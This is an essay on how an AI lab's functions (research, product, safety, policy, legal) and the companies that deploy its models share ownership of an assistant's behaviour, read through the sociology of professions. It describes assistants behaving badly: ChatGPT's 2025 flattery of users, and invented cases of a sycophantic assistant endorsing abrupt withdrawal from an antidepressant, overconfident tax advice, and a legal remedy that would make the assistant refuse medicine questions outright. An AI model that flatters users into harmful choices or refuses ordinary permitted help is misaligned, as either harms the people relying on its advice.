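# Which part of an organization owns the behavior of a general-purpose AI assistant

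## What it means to own an assistant's behavior

A general-purpose AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks on almost any subject. Its behavior is what it says and does across situations, including its tone, the requests it refuses, the advice it gives, and the actions it takes with tools such as a web browser. Many people at the company that built it influence that behavior, and they work in different functions, which are permanent parts of the organization with their own task and reporting line. Often a second company, the deployer, adjusts the assistant further for use by its own staff or customers. Asking who owns the behavior means asking who decides what the assistant should do, who can change its behavior, who can stop the release of a bad version, and who is accountable when it does harm.

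Older software seldom raised the question in this form. A tax program has one job, so its maker can put a product manager in charge of it, hire tax specialists to check the rules, and send every complaint about a wrong deduction to the same team. An assistant may tutor a child in fractions, repair a script, advise on a rash and keep a lonely person company within an hour. Because the same trained model does all of this, a change that makes it a warmer companion may make it a worse tax adviser.

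Records of use support this. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026. They had a language model label ChatGPT's role in each exchange, because the role can change midway through a conversation. ChatGPT was an adviser in 47.6% of exchanges, an assistant carrying out instructions in 38.1% and a companion in 14.2%. Health and finance were the most common topics, and the finance questions included tax calculations. The share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. These figures are rough, since the role labels agreed with human judgment 72% of the time. They also describe heavy users, because the study included only people with at least 100 conversations. Tutoring, which a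 school publisher would give its own department, makes up roughly a tenth of all ChatGPT messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

Use at work is just as mixed. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organizations that use the version of ChatGPT OpenAI sells to large organizations. All five authors work for OpenAI or did the study as its contractors. In a given week, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing, nearly half for technical digital work, and large shares for legal, financial or tax tasks. No single application dominated. Engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of active users at the average firm, executives 9% and finance staff 5%, though job titles were missing for many users. A deployer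 therefore has no obvious department to put in charge of the assistant, either.

### The functions with a stake in it

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the functions that give input on how the company's models should behave: research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal, communications, global affairs "and other functions". Other labs have much the same functions under different names. They publish little about how they judge each one, so this list uses measures common in technology companies.

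- Research designs and trains the models, and it does well when a new model can do things the last one could not.
- Product decides what users get and when, and managers judge it on usage, revenue and shipping on time.
- Safety looks for ways a model could cause serious harm, and its success is a danger found before release or an accident that never happens, which is hard to put in a quarterly review.
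- Policy writes the rules on what people may use the assistant for and often deals with governments as well; good work here means rules that hold up in hard cases and regulators who stay calm.
- Trust and safety enforces those rules on live accounts, where the usual measures are how much abuse it catches, how fast, and how many innocent users it punishes by mistake.
- Legal reads the company's duties under law and contract, and it counts lawsuits and fines avoided.
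- Security keeps intruders away from the company's systems, its data and the models themselves, and a breach is its failure.
- Communications explains the company to the press and the public, and its yardstick is what they then think of it.

Nothing on the list measures whether the assistant gave a particular person good advice. Several functions care about that, and a product manager will hear about bad advice if enough users leave, but good advice is nobody's main metric.

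### Where behavior takes shape

Seven decision points produce the behavior that a user sees. They occur roughly in the order given here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science, cautions that the stages of development often overlap and repeat, and that different companies sometimes carry out different stages.

A behavior specification is a lab's written account of how its model should behave. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Policy, safety and research staff usually write the specification, and the other functions comment on it. It has an effect only if somebody trains the model toward it and tests the model against it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the latest version of its Model Spec.

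Training has two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous body of examples, which gives it wide knowledge but no settled way of treating users. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the plainest public account of this second stage. The company published it after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Trainers first show the model a broad set of good responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Separate signals may track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe or fits the specification, and whether users like it.

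Choosing how much each signal counts is a decision about behavior, even though it looks like an engineering setting, and research staff usually make it. OpenAI's job posting *Agent Post-Training, Personality* describes a team that turns judgments about what makes an agent a good collaborator into tests, training data and reward signals. The team works with product staff, and its members may take a project from the first sign of "a subtle behavioral failure" to launch. Among public descriptions of lab jobs, this one comes close to naming an owner, at least for the agent's manner.

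A system prompt is a set of instructions that the company running an assistant places ahead of the user's messages, and the model takes it into account throughout the conversation. It can set a role, a tone or a list of subjects to avoid. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, so it suits emergency repairs. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 to reduce the model's flattery, and restoring the earlier model took about another 24 hours. Product teams usually maintain the text, and safety or policy staff contribute passages. OpenAI did not name the team that made the April change.

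Several teams test a new model in parallel. OpenAI described automated tests of mathematics, coding and personality; sessions in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels; safety tests; and trials that give the new version to a small number of users and compare their reactions. Research typically runs the automated tests and product runs the user trials, while safety runs its own tests and brings in people to attack the model. Some results carry more weight than others. At OpenAI in spring 2025, a bad result on the safety tests, which dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, could block a launch by itself. OpenAI used tests for invented facts and deception more to track progress, but it has since committed to treating such faults as grounds for blocking a launch too.

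After testing, a person or committee reviews the results and decides whether to launch. In most companies, a product leader or executive makes this decision with advice from safety and legal. The decision is easy when the results agree, but in April 2025 OpenAI's user trials looked good while a few expert testers felt that something was off. In its account, OpenAI identifies the decision-maker only as "we".

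Monitoring begins once the model is released. Product watches usage and complaints, trust and safety looks for abuse, and security looks for attacks. A single team can also work at the earlier points. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a Safeguards team that develops usage rules, influences training, tests for harmful outputs and enforces the rules in real time. The team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. Its work starts from misuse, but ordinary bad advice to an honest user is a different problem and leaves fewer traces in the logs.

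The deployer's settings come last. A retailer that builds a customer-service chatbot on another company's model writes a system prompt for it, connects its own documents, and may add filters. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a division of labor in which OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work. Many of the lab's decisions are only defaults, so a deployer can change the tone, the format or even the point of view.

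The deployer divides the work again among its own teams. GitLab's *AI Model Services Group*, a page in the software company's public handbook, lists a separate team for model selection and leaves purchasing and subscriptions to another group. Even a complete list of teams can leave a gap in responsibility. tianpan.co's *The AI Feature RACI* (2026), a practitioner's opinion piece without data, describes products whose prompt, tests, tools and filters each have an owner, but nobody is responsible for whether the feature works.

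### Four parts of ownership

When people in a company say that a team "owns" a behavior, they may mean any of four things. A team can own a behavior in one of these senses without owning it in the others.

Setting the intended behavior means deciding what counts as right. Until somebody does this, a complaint that the assistant is too chatty or too sure of itself is a matter of taste. One reason OpenAI gives for publishing its specification is that a clear target helps people tell whether a behavior is "a bug or a feature".

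Changing an assistant's behavior requires access to the training data, the reward signals, the system prompt or the filters around the model. Few people can alter a training run, and a policy writer who spots a fault has to persuade them to do it. Training runs are expensive, and other requests are already waiting. Editing the system prompt is quicker, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training, so the old behavior may return in a long or unusual conversation.

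Blocking a release means keeping a version from users until someone has fixed the fault. A company can give a team a veto or require each version to pass a test. The scope of this power also matters, because a safety team that can stop a launch over help with weapons may have no authority to stop one over poor medical advice.

Answering for failures is a duty, whereas the other three are powers. The company usually answers to courts and regulators as a whole, but someone inside it still has to respond to reports of a failure, find the cause and face consequences if the fault recurs. IBM's *Legal accountability* (2025), a page of product documentation, warns that when ownership of a model's development is uncertain, it is unclear who is liable for problems or can answer questions about them. Formal responsibility and knowledge can also belong to different people. *Organisational roles and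 functions for explaining AI*, from the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, gives senior management overall responsibility for whether a system's decisions can be explained to the people they affect, and suggests that managers expect assurances about this from the product manager.

An invented case shows how the four can belong to different groups. Suppose a lab's assistant is too confident about tax law. A freelance designer asks whether she can deduct the rent on the room she works in, and it says yes without first asking, as a careful accountant would, which country she lives in and whether she also sleeps there. The lab's policy group wrote a specification that already tells the assistant to express doubt where it has reason to. The post-training research team could make the model do so, but its reward signals include ratings from users, who rate firm answers above hedged ones, and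 its next training run is about coding. The safety team can block a release over a list of severe harms, but the list doesn't include bad tax advice. Months later the tax office sends the designer a bill. She complains to customer support, which passes the complaint to the legal department, where the lawyers can cite the terms of use but can't change the model.

Policy sets the intended behavior, research can change it, safety can block a release but not over bad tax advice, and legal answers for the failure. Each has done its job as its own managers see it. Correcting the overconfidence is an unclaimed task, meaning work that matters to the outcome but that no function treats as its own. If the designer used the assistant inside bookkeeping software whose maker had written "give short, confident answers" into the system prompt, a second company is involved, and the four parts of ownership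 have to be located there too.

A company may split the four on purpose. Researchers who have spent months on a model want to see it released, so it makes sense to give the veto to someone else, much as firms keep auditors apart from bookkeepers. Size is another argument for a split. OpenAI maintains that nobody can hold the full set of behaviors, the training process and the consequences in their head, so it relies on many contributors and reviewers. This is a strong case for wide consultation but a weaker one for having no one in particular who answers for the behavior, since a chief financial officer signs the accounts without knowing every invoice. The split causes harm when no one is responsible for noticing faults that none of the parts covers, as in the tax example.

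### The evidence available

No study appears to have compared how different labs assign the four parts, or examined whether assistants behave better under one arrangement than another. Little material exists for such a study. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public has limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy their most advanced models, especially those used only internally. Companies withhold some of this information to protect trade secrets, and will probably continue to do so.

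Most of the evidence on ownership comes from outside AI. Sociologists have studied how occupations win and lose tasks, and fieldworkers have watched internal functions try to keep theirs. Historical cases, accident investigations and experiments cover work that several parties shared or that everyone let drop. This research is better at explaining how tasks get lost than at predicting how often an AI lab will lose one. More direct evidence comes from the labs' own documents, the incidents they have had to explain, interviews and surveys with people who do the work, and rules from governments and standards bodies. These sources have their own biases. A company's documents describe the arrangement it wants outsiders to see, and an incident usually becomes public only after something has gone wrong.

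## The theory of how occupations claim, divide and give up tasks

Andrew Abbott, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, gives the fullest account of how groups come to own particular work. Earlier studies of the professions had mostly described their structure and organization and neglected the work itself. In *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), Abbott argued that control of work is central to how a profession develops, and that competition between professions for work is therefore the main fact in their history. He developed this argument into a general theory in *The System of Professions* (1988).

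Abbott's central term is jurisdiction, the link between an occupation and the work it controls. Doctors have jurisdiction over pneumonia because they treat it and nearly everyone accepts that they should. The link is never permanent, and Abbott wanted to explain how occupations win it, share it, lose it or give it up.

### How a problem becomes someone's work

Most problems leave more room for interpretation than a broken leg does. A priest can see a heavy drinker as a sinner, while a judge sees an offender and a doctor sees a patient. In Abbott's account, an occupation claims such a problem through diagnosis, inference and treatment.

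Diagnosis means gathering the facts that the occupation considers relevant and putting the case in a category. Treatment is what the occupation then does about the case. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the right treatment doesn't follow directly from the category, and it makes experts hard to replace. If every case in a category gets the same treatment, an employer can write the rule down and hand the work to a clerk. According to a 2019 review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, library cataloguing sank to the clerical level of the occupation once librarians had codified it. Too much inference is also a weakness, because outsiders may doubt that experts who reason from scratch in every case have any method.

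Abstract knowledge, such as anatomy or the theory of contracts, underlies the three acts. Practitioners use it less directly than the public supposes, and doctors do much of their daily work from habit and experience. Abbott considers abstract knowledge important because it lets a group take on new problems. A boiler repairer who understands the theory of heat can make a case for looking after refrigerators too, but one who knows only how to fix a single make of boiler cannot. Psychiatrists and psychotherapists took over personal troubles from the clergy partly by redescribing those troubles in their own professional terms.

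### A question about a prescribed medicine

An invented case shows how much depends on diagnosis. A woman who has taken an antidepressant for ten months feels well and asks a lab's assistant whether she can stop. The assistant congratulates her and says that she knows her own body best and that stopping sounds reasonable. It doesn't mention that people usually come off these drugs gradually, with the prescriber's help, because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. She stops that night, spends a week dizzy and sleepless, and reports the conversation through a feedback form.

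The diagnosis starts when she chooses a complaint type from the form's menu. If she picks "incorrect information", her report goes to the people who test accuracy, and they see it as a medical error. They add better answers written by doctors to the training data and test the next model on questions about withdrawal.

Suppose she picks "harmful content" instead, and a support worker forwards the report to the legal department. The lawyers see a possible claim against the company, and may also worry that the assistant is doing something only a licensed doctor should do. Their treatment is a disclaimer, or an instruction in the system prompt to refuse questions about stopping medicines.

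The team that works on the assistant's personality would notice the congratulations and treat them as a tone problem, specifically sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. They would adjust the reward signals so that the model agrees less readily. A product manager reading the same transcript might see a user who wanted a quick answer and got no useful next step. She would add a button that finds the nearest pharmacist and judge it by how many people press it.

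All four diagnoses are reasonable, but each leaves out facts that matter to another. Under the lawyers' remedy, the assistant may refuse to answer the next user and leave them unaware that stopping antidepressants overnight is risky. The personality team could make the assistant less warm without correcting its bad advice. Better medical answers would correct that advice, but the flattery might return when somebody asks whether to quit a job. The pharmacist button mainly helps users who already suspect they should ask a pharmacist.

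The diagnosis also determines when the work is finished. The lawyers can close the case when the disclaimer is in place, and the product manager can close it when enough people press the button. Neither has a reason to check whether users who stop their medicines now do so safely.

### Law, public opinion and the workplace

In Abbott's scheme, occupational groups claim tasks in three arenas. In law, they ask legislatures and courts for exclusive rights, which are precise and slow to change. In public, they ask for trust and for the authority to define what kind of problem something is. Most people have a simple picture of each occupation, assuming, for example, that all doctors are much alike and do the same things. In the workplace, the claim is about who actually does the job, and the boundaries between occupations blur.

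Abbott attributed much of this blurring to workplace assimilation, in which people who work side by side learn a practical version of each other's skills without the theory. Johannessen (2018), in *Workplace assimilation and professional jurisdiction*, applied the idea to nurses, who learn on the job to blur the boundary between nursing and medicine, even though the law defines few occupational boundaries more carefully.

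Formal agreements may have little effect on daily work. From the 1930s the American Bar Association negotiated agreements with rival occupations over who could do what. It reached agreements with collection agencies in 1937, real estate agents in 1942 and accountants in 1944. Lawyers generally counted these among their chief achievements with other professions. Abbott gave them little space in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* because he judged that they had little to do with what happened in workplaces. Lawyers in New York and Pennsylvania had to keep renegotiating with bankers and credit men, which suggested to him that practitioners ignored at least the state-level agreements.

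For an AI assistant, the law mostly deals with the company as a whole, and so does the public, which can rarely tell a lab's policy function from its safety function. The contest over the medicine question therefore happens almost entirely in the workplace, where written boundaries matter least. A lab's published account of who is responsible for what may be sincere and still describe daily work no better than the lawyers' agreements did.

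### Six ways to settle a claim

A settlement is the arrangement, often temporary, by which rivals divide or rank their claims to a task. Abbott distinguished six.

- Under full control, one occupation has the whole task and others stay out. Physicians in the United States have a legal monopoly on surgery, as Schneewind (2024), in *The Social Drama of Daily Work*, notes.
- Under subordination, a lower-ranking occupation does part of the work under the direction of a higher one, as nurses do under doctors. English solicitors relied on managing clerks in the same way, and by one estimate there were about five clerks to each solicitor in 1939. Subordinates learn the business, which is a risk for those above them. When the English state began taking over legal work in the late nineteenth century, some managing clerks went to work for the state, according to *Jurisdictional Conflicts*.
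- In a division of labor, two occupations hold separate parts of the work as equals. Accountants and actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have such an arrangement. Avrahampour (2015) examined how it shifted in the mid-twentieth century, when actuaries expanded from what had been a limited area.
- Intellectual control means that one occupation keeps authority over the theory while others do much of the practice. American psychiatrists were in this position in the mid-twentieth century, when psychologists and social workers were providing more and more of the country's psychotherapy.
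- Advisory control is a right to interpret or comment on another group's work without directing it. A hospital chaplain can help a patient make sense of an operation but has no say in whether the surgeon performs it. Abbott observed that an advisory role may be the beginning of a takeover, or it may be all that a group has left after losing one.
- In a division by client, rivals do similar work for different people. In eighteenth-century England, physicians attended the rich, and apothecaries treated many of those who couldn't afford a physician.

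A lab could settle the medicine question in any of these ways. It could give a medical team full control over health answers, so that nobody changes them without that team's approval. If the policy group writes the rule on medicines and research staff train the model to follow it, the policy group has intellectual control. It holds one of the four parts of ownership, setting the intended behavior, but cannot itself change what the assistant does. Doctors hired to comment on sample answers have advisory control and hold none of the four parts. A lab might also divide the work by client, with clinicians supervising the version it sells to hospitals and a product team running the public one. If the woman who asked about her antidepressant had used a hospital's website, her answer would then have had a different owner and might have been different.

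### How a vacancy opens and spreads

In Abbott's theory, jurisdictions are exclusive, so a group that wants a task must either find it vacant or push out whoever holds it. A change in one jurisdiction therefore tends to disturb its neighbors. A group that moves to new work and can't keep up with the old leaves a vacancy. A neighboring group may fill it and leave another vacancy behind. The disturbance stops when a group has enough people to take on the extra task without dropping anything.

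Vacancies open when new technology, new laws or new kinds of organization create tasks that nobody has done before, or when a group neglects work that it could have had. An example of neglect in the review of Abbott's book is the design of how people interact with software. Computer scientists ignored it, and some university departments that train librarians began to teach it.

A group can lose work to its own clients. In 1892 R. Pennington, the president of the Law Society, which represented English solicitors, complained that the commercial disputes of the City of London had practically left the High Court. Merchants were tired of the delay and expense and preferred to take their quarrels to an arbitrator, who in Pennington's opinion knew "about as much of law as he does of theology". Abbott recounts this in *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, but he found little evidence that lawyers attacked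 the arbitrators. He counted lawyers' complaints about competitors, and he conceded that this method could miss such a loss. Counting disputes between teams in an AI lab would have the same weakness, since a task that everyone has quietly dropped produces no disputes.

A vacancy can spread inside a lab as well. Suppose the safety team employs three doctors who have got into the habit of checking health answers. A new law requires tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the doctors move to that work. No one decides to give up on health answers. The product team already receives complaints about them, so a product manager takes over the checking. To find the time, she stops reviewing how the assistant tutors children in fractions, and nobody takes over that review.

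Abbott's theory suggests that some group will fill a vacancy, because groups want more work for the money and standing it brings. The sociologist Eric Lybeck asked what happens to a body of knowledge when its holders take on no such work. He called this absence of professional responsibility "ajurisdiction" and used sociology as his example.

In nineteenth-century Germany, the study of society developed inside law faculties, where it had a practical use. American universities then made it a separate set of academic subjects. In the 1920s and 1930s, some American lawyers wanted to study how the law worked in practice, and Yale's law school brought two sociologists into such projects. They left dissatisfied because they thought the lawyers distorted the figures to support reform. When President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal created many government posts for people with this sort of knowledge,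 sociologists were among the last to take them. Most were busy trying to establish their subject as a rigorous science and arguing among themselves. Lawyers and economists did the practical work, and sociology became what Lybeck termed a remainder discipline, a collection of topics that neighboring disciplines hadn't claimed, whose members had great freedom but little effect. Lybeck offered this history to illustrate the concept and did not claim to have proved it.

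The idea applies to a group that knows a great deal about a problem but does not have to act on it. For example, a research team at a lab might measure flattery in chatbots and publish good papers on it, but have no duty to correct the model that the company has released. The team would be ajurisdictional in Lybeck's sense. Correcting the flattery would be an unclaimed task, and people could easily miss that no one had claimed it because the company could point to the team's research.

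### Permission, authority and the work nobody wants

Everett Hughes, who led a school of research on occupations at Chicago from the late 1930s, began with what people at work feel entitled to do and what they feel is beneath them. Schneewind, a historian of China, has set out Hughes's ideas systematically. A license is society's permission for the members of an occupation to do certain work, be paid for it, and judge who is fit to do it. It can rest on law or just custom. A mandate is an accepted claim to go further and tell other people how to behave and think in some area of life. Schneewind suggests that when an early modern king built a fortress, the stonemasons had a license to build the walls, while the engineers had both a license and a mandate, because the king accepted their ideas about how a fortress should work.

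Inside a lab, the researchers who run post-training have something like a license, because their colleagues accept that other people shouldn't alter a training run. A safety team has a mandate if product managers consider whether a new feature could hurt someone without being asked. A behavior specification is an attempt to gain a mandate. Its writers want everyone in the company to think about the assistant's conduct in the document's terms, and they succeed to the extent that engineers use those terms when no policy person is present.

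Occupations with a strong license insist on judging their own work. Howard Becker, one of Hughes's students, studied musicians who played in Chicago dance halls in the 1940s. The audience wanted a clear beat and a tune they could hum. The musicians needed the audience's money, but they believed that only another musician could tell good playing from bad. Hughes described a quack as a practitioner who pleases clients but not fellow practitioners. That description fits an assistant whose trainers rely heavily on users' ratings. The woman with the antidepressant might well have given her answer five stars on the evening she got it, even though her doctor would have rated it lower.

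Hughes used the term dirty work for tasks that members of an occupation find beneath them. The tasks needn't be physically dirty, and outsiders are bad at guessing which ones they are. Schneewind describes the sociologist Raymond Gold's interviews with 37 Chicago janitors in 1949 and 1950. The janitors hated the garbage, but they equally disliked being called out by tenants at all hours to do repairs, although repair work was cleaner and took more skill. Having to come whenever tenants called offended their pride in running their own day. Schneewind also cites government statisticians in China in the late 1950s, who preferred research and supervision to collecting data. The head of the state statistics bureau pointed out that there could be no research without data, but collecting it remained unpopular.

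People who can't avoid dirty work often pass it down to a lower rank or across to another occupation, which may help their group rise. *Professionalization and Expertise In Care Work* (2015) looked at which tasks British nurses kept and which they gave to health care assistants. Practice was fragmented but broadly fitted a strategy of specializing and discarding other tasks. Abbott describes occupations competing to gain tasks, but these nurses had something to gain by giving some up. They remained unsure, however, that they wanted this kind of profession.

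Reading thousands of everyday conversations to find slightly wrong advice is an obvious candidate for dirty work in an AI lab. It is slow and repetitive, and it doesn't produce a new capability to announce. But the people who do this reading may find it the most interesting part of their job, and the example of the janitors is a reason not to guess how they see it.

A task can also go unassigned when nobody has tried to avoid it. In *Assembling Jobs*, Cohen (2013) studied how several workplaces divided up tasks after installing a DNA sequencer, a machine that reads genetic code. No single person designed the jobs. Many people put them together from pieces that came from four activities. Some people searched for ways to arrange the work, and some received unsolicited requests or suggestions. People also got ideas about who should do the work from doing it, and they drew on notions they already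 had, such as what a technician is for. These ideas then changed as people reconciled, interpreted and applied them.

The medicine case could follow the same course. An engineer corrects one health answer because she happens to be free that afternoon. A colleague remembers this and sends her the next complaint. Within a few months health answers are part of her job, though no manager assigned them to her, and when she leaves the company nobody takes them over. A different task might never become part of anyone's job if nobody looks for a way to handle it, asks for it or has done it before, and it doesn't fit anyone's idea of their role.

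People use ordinary objects to keep track of these boundaries. Cohen (2016) cites research in which engineers, technicians and assembly workers used drawings and machines to mark who was responsible for what. In a software company, the bug tracker probably serves the same purpose. If it has no category for bad advice from the assistant, an engineer who notices some has nowhere to record it.

### Whether product and safety teams are professions

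Abbott wrote about doctors, lawyers and librarians, so his theory may not apply to product managers or AI safety researchers. Nobody needs a license to do these jobs, and the knowledge they require changes from year to year. Most definitions of a profession would exclude them. Anteby, Chan and DiBenigno (2016) compare several such definitions. One defines a profession by a fixed set of traits that other occupations lack, another by a series of historical stages that an occupation must pass through, and a third by a monopoly that the group has persuaded the state and the public to grant. AI safety researchers have no such monopoly, and their field is too new to have passed through many stages.

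Abbott gives the objection some support. In a passage quoted in the review of his book, he wrote that "many occupations fight for turf", but only professions use abstract knowledge to annex new areas. If a product team has no such knowledge, the part of his theory that explains how groups claim new problems may not apply to it.

However, as Anteby and colleagues point out, Abbott admitted in the book's conclusion that he had used "profession" very loosely and had largely ignored the question of when a group becomes one. For *Jurisdictional Conflicts*, he studied lawyers' complaints about unqualified people doing legal work in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. The lawyers' chief competitors were corporations in America and the state in England, both of which could take work from lawyers without being professions by any definition.

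Licenses matter even less in the workplace arena. If nurses do some of a doctor's work despite licensing laws, the lack of such laws in a software company is little reason to expect that people there won't compete for tasks or avoid them. Groups also have other ways to keep outsiders away. *Boundary work and social closure*, a chapter in an open textbook, lists registration and examinations, but also control over access to resources that others want. A research team that decides who may use the computers for a training run has this kind of control.

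The point about abstract knowledge is harder to answer, and the answer differs between functions. A lab's lawyers belong to an old profession with a large body of theory. Safety researchers have general ideas about how a system could be misused or go wrong, which they can apply to almost any new feature, but these ideas are new and the researchers disagree about them. Product teams have the user trial. It involves little theory but is easy to apply to new problems, because a product manager can describe any behavior, whether flattery or advice about a medicine, by its effect on how often people come back. Abbott might have counted this as technique rather than abstraction, but it lets a product team bring numbers to a discussion of any subject, and doctors on an advisory panel may not have any.

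The theory describes reasonably well how a fault in an assistant becomes one team's responsibility, but it is less useful for predicting which team's. The reviewer of Abbott's book found the same of professions in general. Abbott's theory has many variables and no formula for weighing them, so it can help predict where groups will clash but not who will win.

A company also differs from a society in having someone in charge. Doctors and clergy had no common boss who could tell them which would look after the unhappy. A lab's chief executive can move health answers from one team to another, and move them back a month later. Settlements inside a lab are therefore likely to be less stable than those between professions, and to depend more on whom the executives listen to. It is uncertain how far such decisions determine who does the work. Burton, Cohen and Lounsbury (2016) describe what researchers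 know about how organizations allocate tasks as "limited and contested", and at the sites with the DNA sequencer many people besides the managers helped allocate them. An executive can settle a dispute between two teams that both want a task, but can't assign a task that no one has told her about.

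## Fieldwork on how internal functions keep or lose a task

Abbott's theory explains contests between occupations better than it explains why one function in an organization keeps its work while a very similar one loses it. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, Huising (2015) compared two groups of safety specialists at a large American research university, which she called Eastern. Both groups had the same formal authority over the same scientists. When the university reorganized, one group kept all of its work, while managers took away much of the other's.

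### Two safety groups in the same 71 laboratories

Eastern's health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and its biosafety officers oversaw biological ones such as viruses and toxins. The two groups had similar qualifications, and both helped laboratories obtain licenses, trained researchers and checked that they followed the law. Of Eastern's more than 500 laboratories, 71 used both kinds of material and so dealt with both groups. Huising based her comparison on those 71. She shadowed the specialists five days a week for four months, returned several days a month over 22 months, and conducted 61 interviews.

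The groups had made different choices about menial work. The health physicists did all of it themselves. They delivered supplies, collected waste, calibrated Geiger counters and wiped floors and sinks to test for contamination, which took them into each laboratory two or three times a month. Huising mentions one with a doctorate in nuclear medicine who lay on his back under a bench to check a sink trap. The biosafety officers kept the expert work, such as reading research plans and assigning risk levels. They left waste and emergencies to contractors, the facilities department and the laboratories, and they inspected once a year by appointment. These choices came from the different styles of the people who founded the groups, in 1949 and 1977, and were not forced by the law or the budget.

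The health physicists did better than the biosafety officers, although Hughes and Abbott would have expected the opposite, since both thought that a profession gains by passing low-status tasks to others. On their rounds, the health physicists learned things that were not in any research plan. One with 40 years at Eastern watched for tense laboratories and visited them more often, because people who are close to publishing make mistakes. A colleague who found a contaminated needle in the wrong bin listened to a researcher complain that the training was confusing, left the right container and had the whole laboratory retrained within a week. The biosafety officers dealt with similar mistakes by issuing reprimands at the annual inspection. Many of the researchers they reprimanded did not understand the disposal rules, and the officers were not always much help. One officer gave a wrong answer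 when a graduate student asked where to put a needle that had both blood and radioactive material on it.

For decades the difference had no visible consequences. In 1999, inspectors from the US Environmental Protection Agency visited Eastern. They found no major violations, but they were alarmed that nobody could tell them which people and procedures kept the laboratories in order. To avoid fines, Eastern agreed to create a management system. The inspectors had looked mainly at chemicals, which neither group handled, but the new system covered both groups. It moved routine compliance to the academic departments, each of which hired a coordinator, and put two new managers above the specialists. Both groups cooperated only superficially and refused to write down what they knew. But the system also gave researchers somewhere to take their complaints.

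Researchers raised seven complaints about the health physicists' practices, and the health physicists settled all seven in the laboratories. Of the 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, two ended there and 11 reached managers. Both sets of complaints included slow licenses, needle disposal and the rule on closed doors. Managers responded to the 11 by making the officers write down their procedures and adapt them to the researchers' needs. Once the procedures were written down, departments could oversee much of the work without the officers. Managers also gave the disposal of biological needles and broken glass to the health physicists, who received extra staff and money for it.

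A function can lose authority over a requirement that it had every right to make, as happened with the rule on doors. Health physicists and biosafety officers both required closed doors, and researchers disliked the rule because they went in and out all day with their hands full. A health physicist who found a door open would let people complain, agree that the rule was a nuisance, repeat it and check again over the next two days. The biosafety officers admonished laboratories once a year and never heard the complaints. When the coordinators asked which regulation required closed doors, the officers admitted that none did and that the rule was their own professional judgment. Eastern changed the policy and replaced the signs.

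The health physicists had what Huising calls relational authority, the capacity to get people to comply voluntarily. She argues that formal authority and expertise are poor substitutes for it when people never asked for advice and can complain to a boss they share with the adviser.

### What the comparison implies for a behavior team

Many rules about an assistant's behavior rest on judgment, as the door rule did. A policy group may write that the assistant should ask which country a user lives in before answering a tax question, but few laws require anything so specific. The rule burdens other people, perhaps a product manager whose users dislike being questioned. If she asks an executive which regulation requires the extra question, the policy group is in the same position as the biosafety officers.

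A behavior team that writes a specification and reviews each model shortly before launch works much as those officers did. Its equivalent of the waste round would be reading transcripts, cleaning up training examples or repairing a broken test the night before a training run. This work could teach the team, for instance, that the people rating answers tend to prefer long ones, which nobody would have written down. The engineers whose work the team wants to change would also owe it favors. The OpenAI team that shapes agents' personality in post-training seems closer to this way of working than a team that only comments on drafts.

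Formal authority is probably not enough without hands-on work, although Eastern is a single university and the two groups may have differed in ways that Huising did not identify. She also names conditions that an AI lab may not meet. No organized group of technicians was competing for the menial tasks at Eastern, and the researchers did not want to run safety themselves. In a lab, engineers already build the training data and tests, and research and product staff may want to decide the assistant's behavior. The health physicists also had the right to enter any laboratory that used their materials, whereas a behavior team may have to ask for access to a training run.

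A harder problem is that the study measured authority, not safety. The two groups' choices had led to no difference in recorded accidents, so there is no evidence that the health physicists' laboratories were safer. Their method could even hide problems. One of them explained that if you fix a problem on the spot, "No one complains, there is no record". Similarly, if an engineer corrects an assistant's flattery in one training run without recording it, the next team has no warning that it may return. The inspectors objected to Eastern for much the same reason. They saw good results but could not tell whether anyone could repeat them. A behavior team therefore needs to do the menial work and also write down what it finds, a step the health physicists refused to take.

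### Evasion and entrenchment

Colleagues can weaken a function without complaining about it. In *Professions and (New) Management Occupations as a Contested Terrain*, Heusinkveld, Gabbioneta and colleagues (2018) review several field studies of new management functions that work alongside older professions. In one, Waring and Currie studied a hospital's introduction of a patient-safety system in which risk managers would collect and manage what doctors knew about errors. The doctors saw this as a threat to their independence. Some took over the risk managers' techniques and ran them as part of medicine, some adapted the techniques to suit their own habits, and in the most extreme cases, doctors bypassed the system. The reviewers call the first response "reverse colonization" because doctors used the managers' tools to keep the managers out.

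A research team could do the same with a behavior specification. It might write and run its own tests of honesty or warmth and report that the model had passed, leaving the policy group no reason to look further. The result could be good, since researchers know the model best, and a function whose methods others adopt has in one sense succeeded. But the group that wrote the specification would no longer decide what counted as meeting it.

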